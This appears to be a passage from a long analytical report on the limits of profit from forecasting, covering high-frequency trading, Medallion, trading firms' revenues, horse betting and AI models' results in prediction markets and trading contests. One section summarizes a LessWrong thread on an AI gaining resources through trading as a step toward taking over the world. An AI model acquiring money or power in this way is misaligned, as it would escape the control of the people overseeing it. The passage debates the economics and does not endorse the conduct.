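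Within its rules, the simulation strongly favored the trader. The trader's orders never moved the price, and the offers it accepted stayed in the book, so it could profit from the same offer repeatedly. It also paid no fees. At 1.2 cents for buying and selling each share, fees would have taken $2.3 billion of the $3.4 billion. A real trader would also miss many opportunities. One who caught a tenth of them would have earned about $2.1 billion across the whole market. Preliminary results for 2009, a calmer year, were about half as large.

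But the rules barred the trader from posting limit orders, trading futures or exchange-traded funds, or holding a position for more than ten seconds. The time limit matters most for forecasting, since raising it from one second to ten multiplied the profit by about 28.

The square-root law gives a rough estimate of the profit from knowing prices a day ahead. Suppose every US share had a daily volatility of 2%, and the trader took positions equal to 5% of each day's volume and closed them a day later. The trader's orders would then make up 10% of all trading, which is about the highest share for which the law has good support. Prices would move by an average of 1.6% a day, up or down, and price impact would cost about 0.6% for the round trip. The remaining 1%, on $2.6 trillion of positions a year, would be a profit of $26 billion. Doubling the volatility would double this figure. Unlike the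 ten-second bound, this estimate allows for price impact, but it assumes that nobody responds to a trader who is always right.

### Profits from speed

Later studies of fast trading have mostly looked at narrower opportunities. Some counted the times when the same US share had different prices on different exchanges. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) points out that these counts give only upper bounds, because they don't show which price differences a trader could have acted on in time.

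They instead measured profits that traders actually made by being first. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related assets elsewhere become too cheap. Fast traders rush to accept these offers while market makers rush to cancel them. Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so the researchers obtained every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, including failed attempts. Their data cover 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

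A typical share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. Across all 350 companies, the winners' profits were 0.42 basis points of the total value traded, or 42p for every £10,000.

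At that rate, traders would have earned $4.8 billion from races in the world's stock markets in 2018 and $6.5 billion in 2020. Allowing for the unusual volatility of 2020 raises the second figure to $7.0 billion. The 2018 figure could be from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how one defines a race. All these estimates extrapolate from nine weeks on one exchange and leave out futures, bonds and currencies.

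The same six firms won 82% of the races. They had no better forecast than the losers, since everyone in a race is reacting to the same public news. Someone who could predict the jump in Chicago a second early could accept the cheap offers without racing. That forecaster might take much of the racers' income, but the profit would still be limited by the number of offers that market makers had failed to update.

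### What losing investors pay

Another way to estimate the available profit is to add up the losers' losses. The best-known total for the United States, from French's *Presidential Address* (2008), instead measures how much more investors spent on owning and trading US shares than they would have if everyone had held the whole market. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006, and was $101.8 billion in 2006.

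A forecaster could not have won this money by trading, because French counted fund managers' fees, institutions' management costs, commissions and dealers' profits, and excluded gains and losses between investors. Only $6.2 billion of the spending in 2006 was market-making profit. The figure does measure how much investors pay to try to beat the market, which stayed close to two-thirds of a percent of the market's value from 1980 to 2006. Trading costs fell from 1.46% of the value traded to 0.11% over that period, but investors traded more and moved money into mutual funds and hedge funds.

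*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading records of Taiwan's stock market from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP, while institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year. Almost all the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which accept existing offers. Unsuccessful traders on Polymarket lose money in much the same way.

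Commissions and transaction taxes made up about two-thirds of the 2.2%, so perhaps 0.75% of GDP went to people who traded better. In 2006, according to French's data, individuals directly held 24.2% of a US market worth about $15.5 trillion. If they had lost to other traders at the Taiwanese rate, about 1.3% of their holdings a year, they would have lost roughly $48 billion. The true figure was probably much lower, because individuals in Taiwan traded unusually often.

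The number of such losers can also shrink. Individuals directly held 47.9% of US shares in 1980 and 21.5% in 2007, as their money moved into mutual funds. French concluded that if amateurs' mistakes were a source of profit, a growing number of professionals were competing for fewer of them.

### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, has the best long record of profits from forecasting. From 1988 to 2018 it returned an average of 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start would have grown to almost $400 million (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*).

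Nobody could have earned that return on a large sum. At the same rate, $1 million would have become about $4 trillion, whereas the fund's trading profits over the same period were about $100 billion, according to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*. Medallion has not accepted outside money since 1993, and it pays out its profits. It held about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, although it earned more than 29% after fees in each of those years. If it had reinvested its profits and somehow still earned 29% a year, it would have grown to almost $100 billion.

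Whyte reports two signs that size limits the fund. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, says that many funds with a good idea take in more money, put it into the same trades, and become less profitable. Renaissance's funds for outside investors, which use different strategies, have also done far worse than Medallion. In 2018 two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%. A 76% gain on $10 billion is about $7.6 billion, more than the central estimate for all the world's stock-market speed races that year.

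Medallion's forecasts seem to be only slightly better than chance. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If each trade gained or lost the same amount, the average gain would be 1.5 cents for each dollar at stake. A trader who made 1,000 independent trades a year with this edge would lose money about one year in three. With a million trades a year, the expected profit would be 15 standard deviations above zero, and a losing year would be almost impossible. Medallion makes a great many trades, though they are not fully independent.

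The 66% also overstates how much the fund earns on each position. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Renaissance, told Whyte that cheap borrowing is an overlooked part of the explanation. A fund with $10 billion of capital and $50 billion of positions needs to earn only about 13% on the positions, before interest, to make 66% on its capital. Borrowing on that scale is much safer for a fund with steady profits from many small trades than for one like Situational Awareness, which makes a few large bets.

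### Why skill shows in dollars, not percentages

Most funds welcome new money. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green's *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) showed how this can make a skilled manager look ordinary. In their model, investors judge managers' skill from past returns and give more money to those who seem good. A larger fund earns a lower return because its trades move prices further and its best ideas run out. Investors keep adding money until they expect no more than the market return after fees.

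Suppose a manager can beat the market by 10% on a very small sum, and each additional $1 billion invested lowers that margin by one percentage point.

| Money the manager trades with | Return above the market | Profit above the market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 9% | $90 million |
| $3 billion | 7% | $210 million |
| $5 billion | 5% | $250 million |
| $7 billion | 3% | $210 million |
| $10 billion | 0% | $0 |

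The manager can add at most $250 million a year, by trading with $5 billion. With a fee of 1%, investors would put $25 billion into the fund. The manager would trade with $5 billion and invest the rest in the market. The $250 million would cover the fee, so investors would get the market return.

A second manager, who can beat the market by only 4% on a small sum, would trade with $2 billion, add $40 million a year and attract $4 billion. Investors in this fund would also get the market return, so the two managers look equally good by that measure, even though the first adds more than six times as much money a year. They also look equally good by percentage return before fees, because each fund beats the market by 1%.

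A high percentage return can make a fund that refuses new money look better than it is. If the first manager stopped at $1 billion, the fund would beat the market by 9% but make $160 million less a year. Medallion's owners keep most of the profits, so they have no reason to let the fund grow past its most profitable size.

Berk and Green's argument explains why a good past record so often fails to predict a good future one, even among skilled managers. But a large fee income does not prove skill. In the model, investors in active funds earn the market return after fees, whereas French found that US investors as a group spent 0.67% a year for no extra return. Some of them must have left their money with managers who did not beat the market by enough to cover their fees.

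### Trading firms' revenues

Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,500 employees, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025. Anirban Sen of Reuters reported that this was a record and higher than at any Wall Street bank he compared it with, including JPMorgan. Its rivals Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities took in about $12.3 billion and $12.2 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*.

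The figures for 2026 are higher still. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* puts Jane Street's revenue for January to July at more than $40 billion, after a $15 billion loss in July, its first losing month since 2016. Its revenue by the end of June must therefore have been more than $55 billion. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* puts that firm's revenue for April to June at $11.4 billion, almost as much as in the whole of 2025.

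These firms spend heavily on staff, computers and data, so their profits are smaller than their revenue. In the first quarter, Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion, and Hudson River made $7.4 billion on $11.4 billion, or about 64% and 65% of revenue. Hedgeweek reports that Hudson River had about $20 billion of trading capital at the end of an earlier quarter, so its first-quarter profit was more than a third of that sum.

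Nobody outside the firms knows how much of this money comes from better forecasts. Part of it is payment for market making, which rises when nervous investors trade more, and part comes from forecasts over longer periods. Sen attributed some of Jane Street's first-quarter revenue to strategies that hold positions for several minutes to days.

A third source of Jane Street's profits is its stakes in companies, including Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that rising valuations of private companies lifted the firm's profits in 2025, and that its revenue was $15.5 billion in the last three months of that year. In Treynor's terms, gains from these stakes are market gains, which investors can make without anyone else losing.

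Jane Street lost $15 billion in July, partly through its exposure to Situational Awareness and partly on Asian shares outside the AI industry that it expected to rise. A firm that bought from one customer and quickly sold to another could hardly lose so much in a month, so a large part of Jane Street's revenue must come from holding risky positions, whether because it forecasts well or because the assets it owned were rising.

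Even the market-making income is hard to separate from income from forecasting, as it was for the market makers on Polymarket and is for Medallion. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Medallion's returns look less strange when compared with Hudson River Trading's than with those of ordinary investment funds, because fast trading needs a lot of technology and little capital.

### Bill Benter and the Hong Kong races

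Horse racing is a simpler case, because bettors earn nothing for making a market and the price impact of a bet can be calculated with a formula. Bill Benter, an American gambler, began betting on Hong Kong races with a computer model in the 1980s. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that he had won close to $1 billion. His model estimated each horse's chance of winning from its record and other data. Benter explained in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (1994) that he combined these estimates with the public's odds, because the public knew things the model did not.

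In Hong Kong, the track pools all the bets on a race, keeps a percentage and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Each bet on a horse therefore lowers the payout on that horse for everyone who backed it, including the person who placed the bet.

Suppose other people have bet $1 million on a race, $100,000 of it on one horse, and the track keeps 17%. If the horse wins, each dollar bet on it pays $8.30. The public's bets imply that the horse has a 10% chance of winning, but suppose a model correctly estimates 15%. A very small bet then returns about $1.25 on average for each dollar, and larger bets return less per dollar.

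| Bet | Payout per dollar if the horse wins | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | $7.94 | $958 |
| $13,100 | $7.43 | $1,509 |
| $28,000 | $6.67 | about $0 |
| $40,000 | $6.17 | −$3,006 |

The best bet is about $13,100, however rich the bettor is. Improving the model raises the expected profit a great deal at first. If a better model correctly estimated that another horse with the same odds had a 20% chance of winning, the best bet would be about $33,800 and the expected profit about $9,600, more than six times the expected profit on the first horse.

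Even a bettor who knew the winner for certain would be limited by the size of the pool. The most profitable bet would be about $563,000 on a horse that others had backed with $100,000. It would lower the payout to about $1.96 per dollar and earn about $539,000. The bettor could earn more only if other people bet more on the losing horses.

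## AI forecasters in prediction markets and trading contests

Some of the strongest AI models now forecast events more accurately than prediction-market prices do, yet most AI models in public real-money trading contests have lost money. The cause could be poor forecasts, poor trading on good forecasts, or too few people to trade with.

Prediction markets help distinguish forecasting skill from trading profit. Since each contract pays either $1 or nothing, a price of 40 cents implies that the event has about a 40% chance of happening. Once the outcome is known, anyone can check whether the price or the forecast was closer, regardless of what the forecaster won or lost. This is much harder with shares, because no later event reveals what a share was really worth on a given day.

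### When a better forecast makes money

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) worked out how forecasting accuracy turns into profit. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm. They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better.

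Call the forecast *p*, the price *q* and the result *y*. A forecaster who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts, or bets on "no" if that number is negative, makes a profit of

(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² + (*p* − *q*)² − cost of price impact

The first two terms are the market's squared error minus the forecaster's, which is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy. The third term depends only on how far the forecast is from the price.

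Suppose that a contract costs 50 cents and a forecaster puts the chance at 70%. Multiplying every bet by 1,000, the forecaster buys 400 contracts. Without price impact, the average profit depends on the true chance as follows:

| True chance | From accuracy | From disagreement | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| 60% | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| 55% | −$20 | $40 | $20 |
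| 50% | −$40 | $40 | $0 |
| 45% | −$60 | $40 | −$20 |

If the true chance is 55%, the forecast is much further off than the price, but the bet still makes money on average. A bet on an event with two outcomes does so whenever the true chance is on the same side of the price as the forecast.

Gu and colleagues' main result is that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can expect to profit from this rule as long as price impact costs no more than the disagreement term. The forecaster doesn't need to know the true chance. When a formula sets the price instead of an order book, the two terms cancel exactly, and the expected profit equals the forecaster's advantage in accuracy.

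The bid–ask spread and fees can eliminate the profit from a small forecasting advantage. Suppose traders can sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens for 48 cents or buy it for 52, so the market's estimate is about 50%. The exchange also charges 2 cents per contract. A forecaster who puts the chance at 55% buys at a total cost of 54 cents and expects to gain one cent. If the true chance is 53%, the forecaster's estimate was closer than the market's, but the forecaster loses an average of one cent per contract.

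When an event has three or more possible outcomes, the choice of bet matters too. One of Gu and colleagues' examples works like this election:

| Candidate | Forecast | Price | True chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 61% | 10 cents | 5% |
| B | 39% | 89 cents | 10% |
| C | 0% | 1 cent | 85% |

The forecast is very inaccurate, but the prices are worse, with a total squared error of 1.33 compared with 1.12 for the forecast. The forecast and the prices differ most on candidate A, but a forecaster who bets only on A pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents. Gu and colleagues' rule would buy 102 contracts on A, 100 against B and 2 against C. It would make about $72 on average, because a bet against B costs 11 cents and pays $1 nine times out of ten. They proved that any essentially different rule loses money for some forecasters who are more accurate than the market, even without trading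 costs.

### The same forecasts with different bets

To see how much this matters, Gu and colleagues applied several betting rules to 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The table shows the return on the money bet for some of the best forecasters. The last column comes from subtracting the reported difference between the two rules.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return | Return from betting only on the largest disagreement in each event |
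| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.7% | 27.2% | 38.9% | 8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 29.0% | −19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9% | 15.9% | 26.7% | −13.2% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4% | 32.2% | 16.8% | −3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6% | 22.9% | 7.3% | 3.7% |

The first three models were more accurate than the market, but two of them would have lost money by betting only where their forecasts differed most from the market's. The Kelly rule, which treats the forecast as exactly right, would have lost the whole budget with every model in the table except GPT-5.6 Sol. With that model it would have produced an enormous gain, but the margin of error was even larger than the gain.

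A trader could not have earned these returns, because the simulation used real bid and ask prices but let the trader buy any quantity at them. The table also leaves out the weaker forecasters, and most of the 18 models lost money.

Training a model to forecast more accurately can reduce its profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The trained model was right more often than the original but made less money in simulated trading. Training gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however far the price moved. A trader who is right about nine moves of 0.5% and wrong about one move of 6% is right 90% of the time but loses 1.5%.

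Better trading rules can help even when the forecasts don't change. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in a replay of past prediction markets with the forecaster unchanged, explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk clearly improved the results, though the sample was modest.

The simplest mistake is to trade too much. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and a program that traded at random on replays of four Kalshi markets. The AI model lost $110.62 and the random program lost $5.13, because the AI model bought 25 times as many contracts. It lost slightly less on each one, 5.3 cents compared with 6.2. A simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average gained $66.68, nearly all of it in a single Bitcoin market.

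### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade autonomously on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, could search the web, and decided whether to trade in a fixed list of markets. From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves.

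| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Settled Kalshi positions that won | Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | no trades |

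Losing money is common on these exchanges. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) reports that about 69% of 1.54 million Polymarket accounts had lost money in 2026 as of mid-October. Even so, losing a fifth or more of an account in eight weeks is a poor result for any trader.

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the models' forecasts. Weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, and the models were often wrong about the weather. Win rates alone don't prove that the forecasts were at fault, because a trader who pays 10 cents a contract makes money by winning 15% of the time, while one who pays 60 cents loses money by winning 52% of the time. A proper test would compare each model's probabilities with the prices, but the researchers have left that for later work.

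Trading costs probably caused a good part of the losses. The models could not post offers and wait, as successful Polymarket traders tend to do, so they paid the spread on every trade. They also closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the result. Buying at 50 cents and selling at 48 loses 4% of the stake. Doing this five times with the whole account would lose about 18%, roughly what the better models lost.

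Grok 4.20 forecast fairly well but managed risk badly. It had gained 15.5% by 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in under six hours, when several related bets failed together. It lost $928 on one position during the contest.

The Polymarket losses were much smaller, perhaps only because the models bet less there. The paper also exaggerates the difference. It reports an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% for the same month, but the account values imply a loss of about 11% between 15 February and 9 March, which is most of that month.

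Four newer models traded with imaginary money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10%. Three days of results are almost no evidence of skill. The simulation also filled every order, whereas the exchanges had often rejected the first six models' orders because nobody was offering contracts at that price.

### Alpha Arena and other trading contests

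The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models trade assets that have no final result to score a forecast against. The first season ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. They could take positions of up to 20 times their money and had no access to news. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the results.

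| Model | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

With positions that large, one or two bets can decide the ranking or, as in the crystal-ball game, wipe out an account. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so readily (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*).

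The next season began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares in four contests, each with different instructions and $10,000 per model. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their combined $320,000. Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog (2025). The other seven models therefore made a profit only twice in 28 attempts.

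Here too, some models traded far too often. In the contest that Grok 4.20 won by the widest margin, where models could see their rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If every trade were as large as the account and cost 0.05%, Grok would lose about 8% of its money to costs and Qwen about half. This calculation only illustrates how quickly small costs add up, because the real trades varied in size.

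Longer and larger experiments have not found an edge either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts in which the AI model Qwen3-235B traded a dozen joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Neither the AI trading these accounts nor a second group of AI traders could predict whether prices would rise or fall. The second group lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

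The blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the typical model made money in only two. With many models and only a few weeks of trading, luck alone would produce some winners, so one model's success is weak evidence of skill. Grok 4.20, for example, won Alpha Arena in December but lost 20% on Kalshi over the following months.

Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that a working AI strategy would stay secret for a while, because trading on it pays better than attracting followers. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same models to do better inside a hedge fund, where they would have private research and cheaper trading. Alpha Arena's second season, which is meant to allow web searches and longer reasoning, had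 not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

Good forecasters, human or AI, can profit by trading against badly trained AI traders. The models in Alpha Arena's second set of contests lost roughly $107,000 to other traders and the exchange. Zhang (2026) found that AI models from several families consistently chose bad moments in the day to hold a share, even after allowing for how often they held it. Shuffling the order of their decisions greatly reduced the effect. A rival who learned the pattern could try to trade against it.

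### Why tests on past prices mislead

A test on historical data would be cheaper than a live contest and would cover more kinds of market. But if an AI model was trained on text describing how shares crashed in March 2020 and then recovered, its "forecast" for that month may be recalled from that text.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the problem by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and their actual ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

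Imprecise dating of news can also let a test use information from the future. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a rule that bought a share after a headline about good earnings and bet against it after bad news. Many tests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 in the afternoon appears available for a trade at the 4:00 close. With this matching, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. It lost 0.07% when it could use each headline only after publication and traded at the next morning's opening price. The whole apparent edge came from 178 headlines published after the close.

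The choice of shares can create a third kind of false profit. Wang's test used 56 large companies. Holding equal amounts of them would have earned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500, but an investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would still be this large in 2026.

These errors help explain why AI strategies often look good in research papers and then do worse than expected. A study nicknamed "profit mirage" found that performance fell by half or more outside the original test period, according to McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, concluded that short tests on a few selected shares make such strategies look better than they are.

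After guarding against these leaks, Wang tested six AI models in 91 runs covering a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020. No model's choice of shares in any run produced a statistically significant profit beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. A typical pick did about as well as a random share from the same industry. The models favored companies with good news, but the news had almost no relation to returns over the next five days, presumably because prices already reflected it.

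That is a failure of forecasting. Price impact cannot explain it, because each model had only $100,000 to invest in some of the world's most heavily traded shares. But most of the models were small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and a strong forecaster might do better with private data or less popular shares. The test also shows that following instructions is a separate skill from forecasting. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it reliably did, and its largest losses shrank.

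Total returns can be a misleading measure of a model's skill at choosing shares. Researchers at Tsinghua University had ten models trade Chinese shares on prices from January 2024 to April 2026, with the companies' identities hidden. Five beat the market's 36.9% gain, and Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%. But after the effects of investing styles were removed, only Claude Opus 4.7 had gained anything from choosing individual shares, and its gain was 0.2% (klementoninvesting, in *AI cannot pick stocks*).

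AI models may do better at narrower tasks. Bloomberg reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, in a test by Intelligent Alpha, a firm with its own AI-driven fund. A trader can profit from such a forecast only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

### How much money a winning forecast can make

In the most encouraging live result, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a $200 Kalshi account for 26 days in April and May 2026 and had it bet by their rule. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80% after $26 in fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. Only 236 of its 396 orders went through, and these averaged 11 contracts, or less than $11 per order. The trial shows that the rule can stay profitable after real spreads and fees for about a month, but a $200,000 account would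 have needed to trade 1,000 times as many contracts at similar prices to match the return.

Data from the 2024 US elections show how the size of a market can limit the value of a good forecast. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices with public forecasts from statistical models based on opinion polls, which were not AI systems. Each day, an imaginary trader bought one contract in each race, on whichever side was cheap relative to the model's forecast. The table shows the results for a trader using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. The last column shows the results if the trader had made a tenth of all purchases at the same return, without moving the price.

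| Contests | Total purchases on Kalshi | Return | Profit on a tenth of purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidency, national | $168 million | −92% | −$15.5 million |
| Presidency, by state | $47.5 million | −8% | −$380,000 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 5% | $50,500 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 32% | $13,600 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 58% | $13,700 |

None of the three poll-based models would have made money in any group of presidential contests. The clearest success was in the House districts, the smallest markets, where FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were also more accurate than Kalshi's prices. Even a trader who made every purchase in those districts at a 58% return would have earned only about $137,000. A trader with the same share of trading in the Senate races would have earned more than three times as much, even though the return was less than a tenth as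 high.

The national result is weaker evidence than it looks because all 30 days of bets depended on one election, and the models' estimates were close to 50%. A trader who believed The Economist's model bet on Kamala Harris every day and lost everything, but would have more than doubled the money if she had won. The House sample is also small, and Crane and Strumpf say they cannot rule out that the market was unusually inaccurate that week.

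Still, the pattern is consistent with people researching the markets where they can earn the most. On Kalshi, people who had made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. The House contracts opened only six days before the election and attracted little money, so few traders had a reason to study 24 races. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were public, but anyone who used them to buy a large share of those contracts would soon have pushed the prices up to the forecasts. In the national market, a forecaster with an edge of 1% could have earned $168,000 on a tenth of the purchases, about 12 times as much as in the districts.

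## Whether the limits hold as forecasting improves

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, expects the first superhuman AI to be used for trading. In a March 2026 social media post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he argued that financial markets are "almost by definition" the easiest place to make money fast with such a system. He argued that the first lab to build one would "keep it quiet for as long as they could", because it would earn more from trading than from selling access.

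A trader needs no product or customers and can reinvest each day's profit the next day. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an article in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, mentions that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, once had a small project inside Google to apply AI to investing.

### The argument over 2% a day

The LessWrong forum thread *potential bottlenecks to taking over the world* contains the opposing case. It begins with a short story about an AI that finds the stock market of limited use because prices are already fairly accurate and the AI starts with little money. One reader replied that an AI combining many sources of information might make 2% a day by anticipating other traders. The story's author thought this possible with a small account but much harder with a large one.

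Another commenter argued that the number of shares for sale limits the profit from a better forecast. Suppose a drug company's shares cost $10, and an AI works out that they will be worth $20 when a trial ends. Only so many shares are for sale between $10 and $20, and buying them pushes the price to $20.

The first reader answered that the AI could research another company by running more copies of itself, whereas a hedge fund cannot quickly double its brainpower. Another supporter added that rivals could not easily imitate the AI's methods, so its edge would last until those rivals left the market. Someone else predicted that a trader who foresaw short-term price changes could profit until other people became "afraid to trade", and could then charge a wide spread on any trades they still had to make.

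The supply of shares limits the profit from each discovery, but more computing power can produce more discoveries. The two sides disagree about how many worthwhile discoveries there are and who will still be trading after the AI has used them.

### What compounding adds

At 2% a day, $1 million becomes $1 billion in 349 trading days, or about 17 months. By comparison, Medallion's average of 66% a year is about 0.2% a day.

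Small accounts can grow even faster than 2% a day. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a startup founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is growth of about 5% a day. Another seven months at that rate would have produced more than $100 billion, but the founder said he could not repeat it because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

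Suppose the 2% trader's capacity is $100 million, so it can make at most $2 million a day. Its money grows exponentially for about 233 days and then linearly.

| Trading days | Money with no limit | Money with a capacity of $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 252 (one year) | $147 million | $139 million |
| 504 (two years) | $21.6 billion | $643 million |
| 756 (three years) | $3.2 trillion | $1.15 billion |

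The limit hardly matters in the first year. After that, the trader needs about 450 days to get from $100 million to $1 billion.

A large AI lab could start with $100 million instead of $1 million. At 2% a day, it would make $2 million a day immediately, or about $500 million a year, and compounding would add nothing. Its profit would depend on the strategy's capacity and how long the edge lasted. To match Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue of $39.6 billion, it would need to make $157 million a day, which would require a capacity of about $7.9 billion at the same 2% return.

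### More accurate forecasts

Forecasting accuracy has a limit, and nobody knows how close today's best forecasters are to it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own test. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

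Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast much better than the best people. It estimates the ceiling by analogy with three earlier improvements. Each estimate is for an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that does happen. The first two columns below come from the post. The other two are calculations that assume the AI is well calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 60% happen 60% of the time.

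| Improvement used as a guide | Best possible AI's average forecast | Typical gap from a 50-cent price | Profit in Kyle's model, relative to a perfect forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction markets over simple statistical models | 54% | 14 cents | 28% |
| The best forecasting team over other professionals | 56% | 17 cents | 35% |
| Chess programs over human champions | 62% | 24 cents | 49% |

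An average forecast of 54% for events that happened, compared with the market's 50%, can reflect a very large trading edge, because even a good forecaster rates some of those events as unlikely. Suppose the AI assigns a 64% chance to half of all events and 36% to the rest, and these chances are correct. Of the events that happen, 64% will have had the higher forecast, so the average is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. The AI's forecasts always differ from the price by 14 cents, which is a very large edge on a 50-cent contract.

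These ceilings are rough guesses, and the profit column applies Kyle's model to yes-or-no events, which it was not designed for. Still, the highest ceiling allows three times as much predictable variance as the lowest but only 1.7 times the profit, because market makers charge more as forecasts improve.

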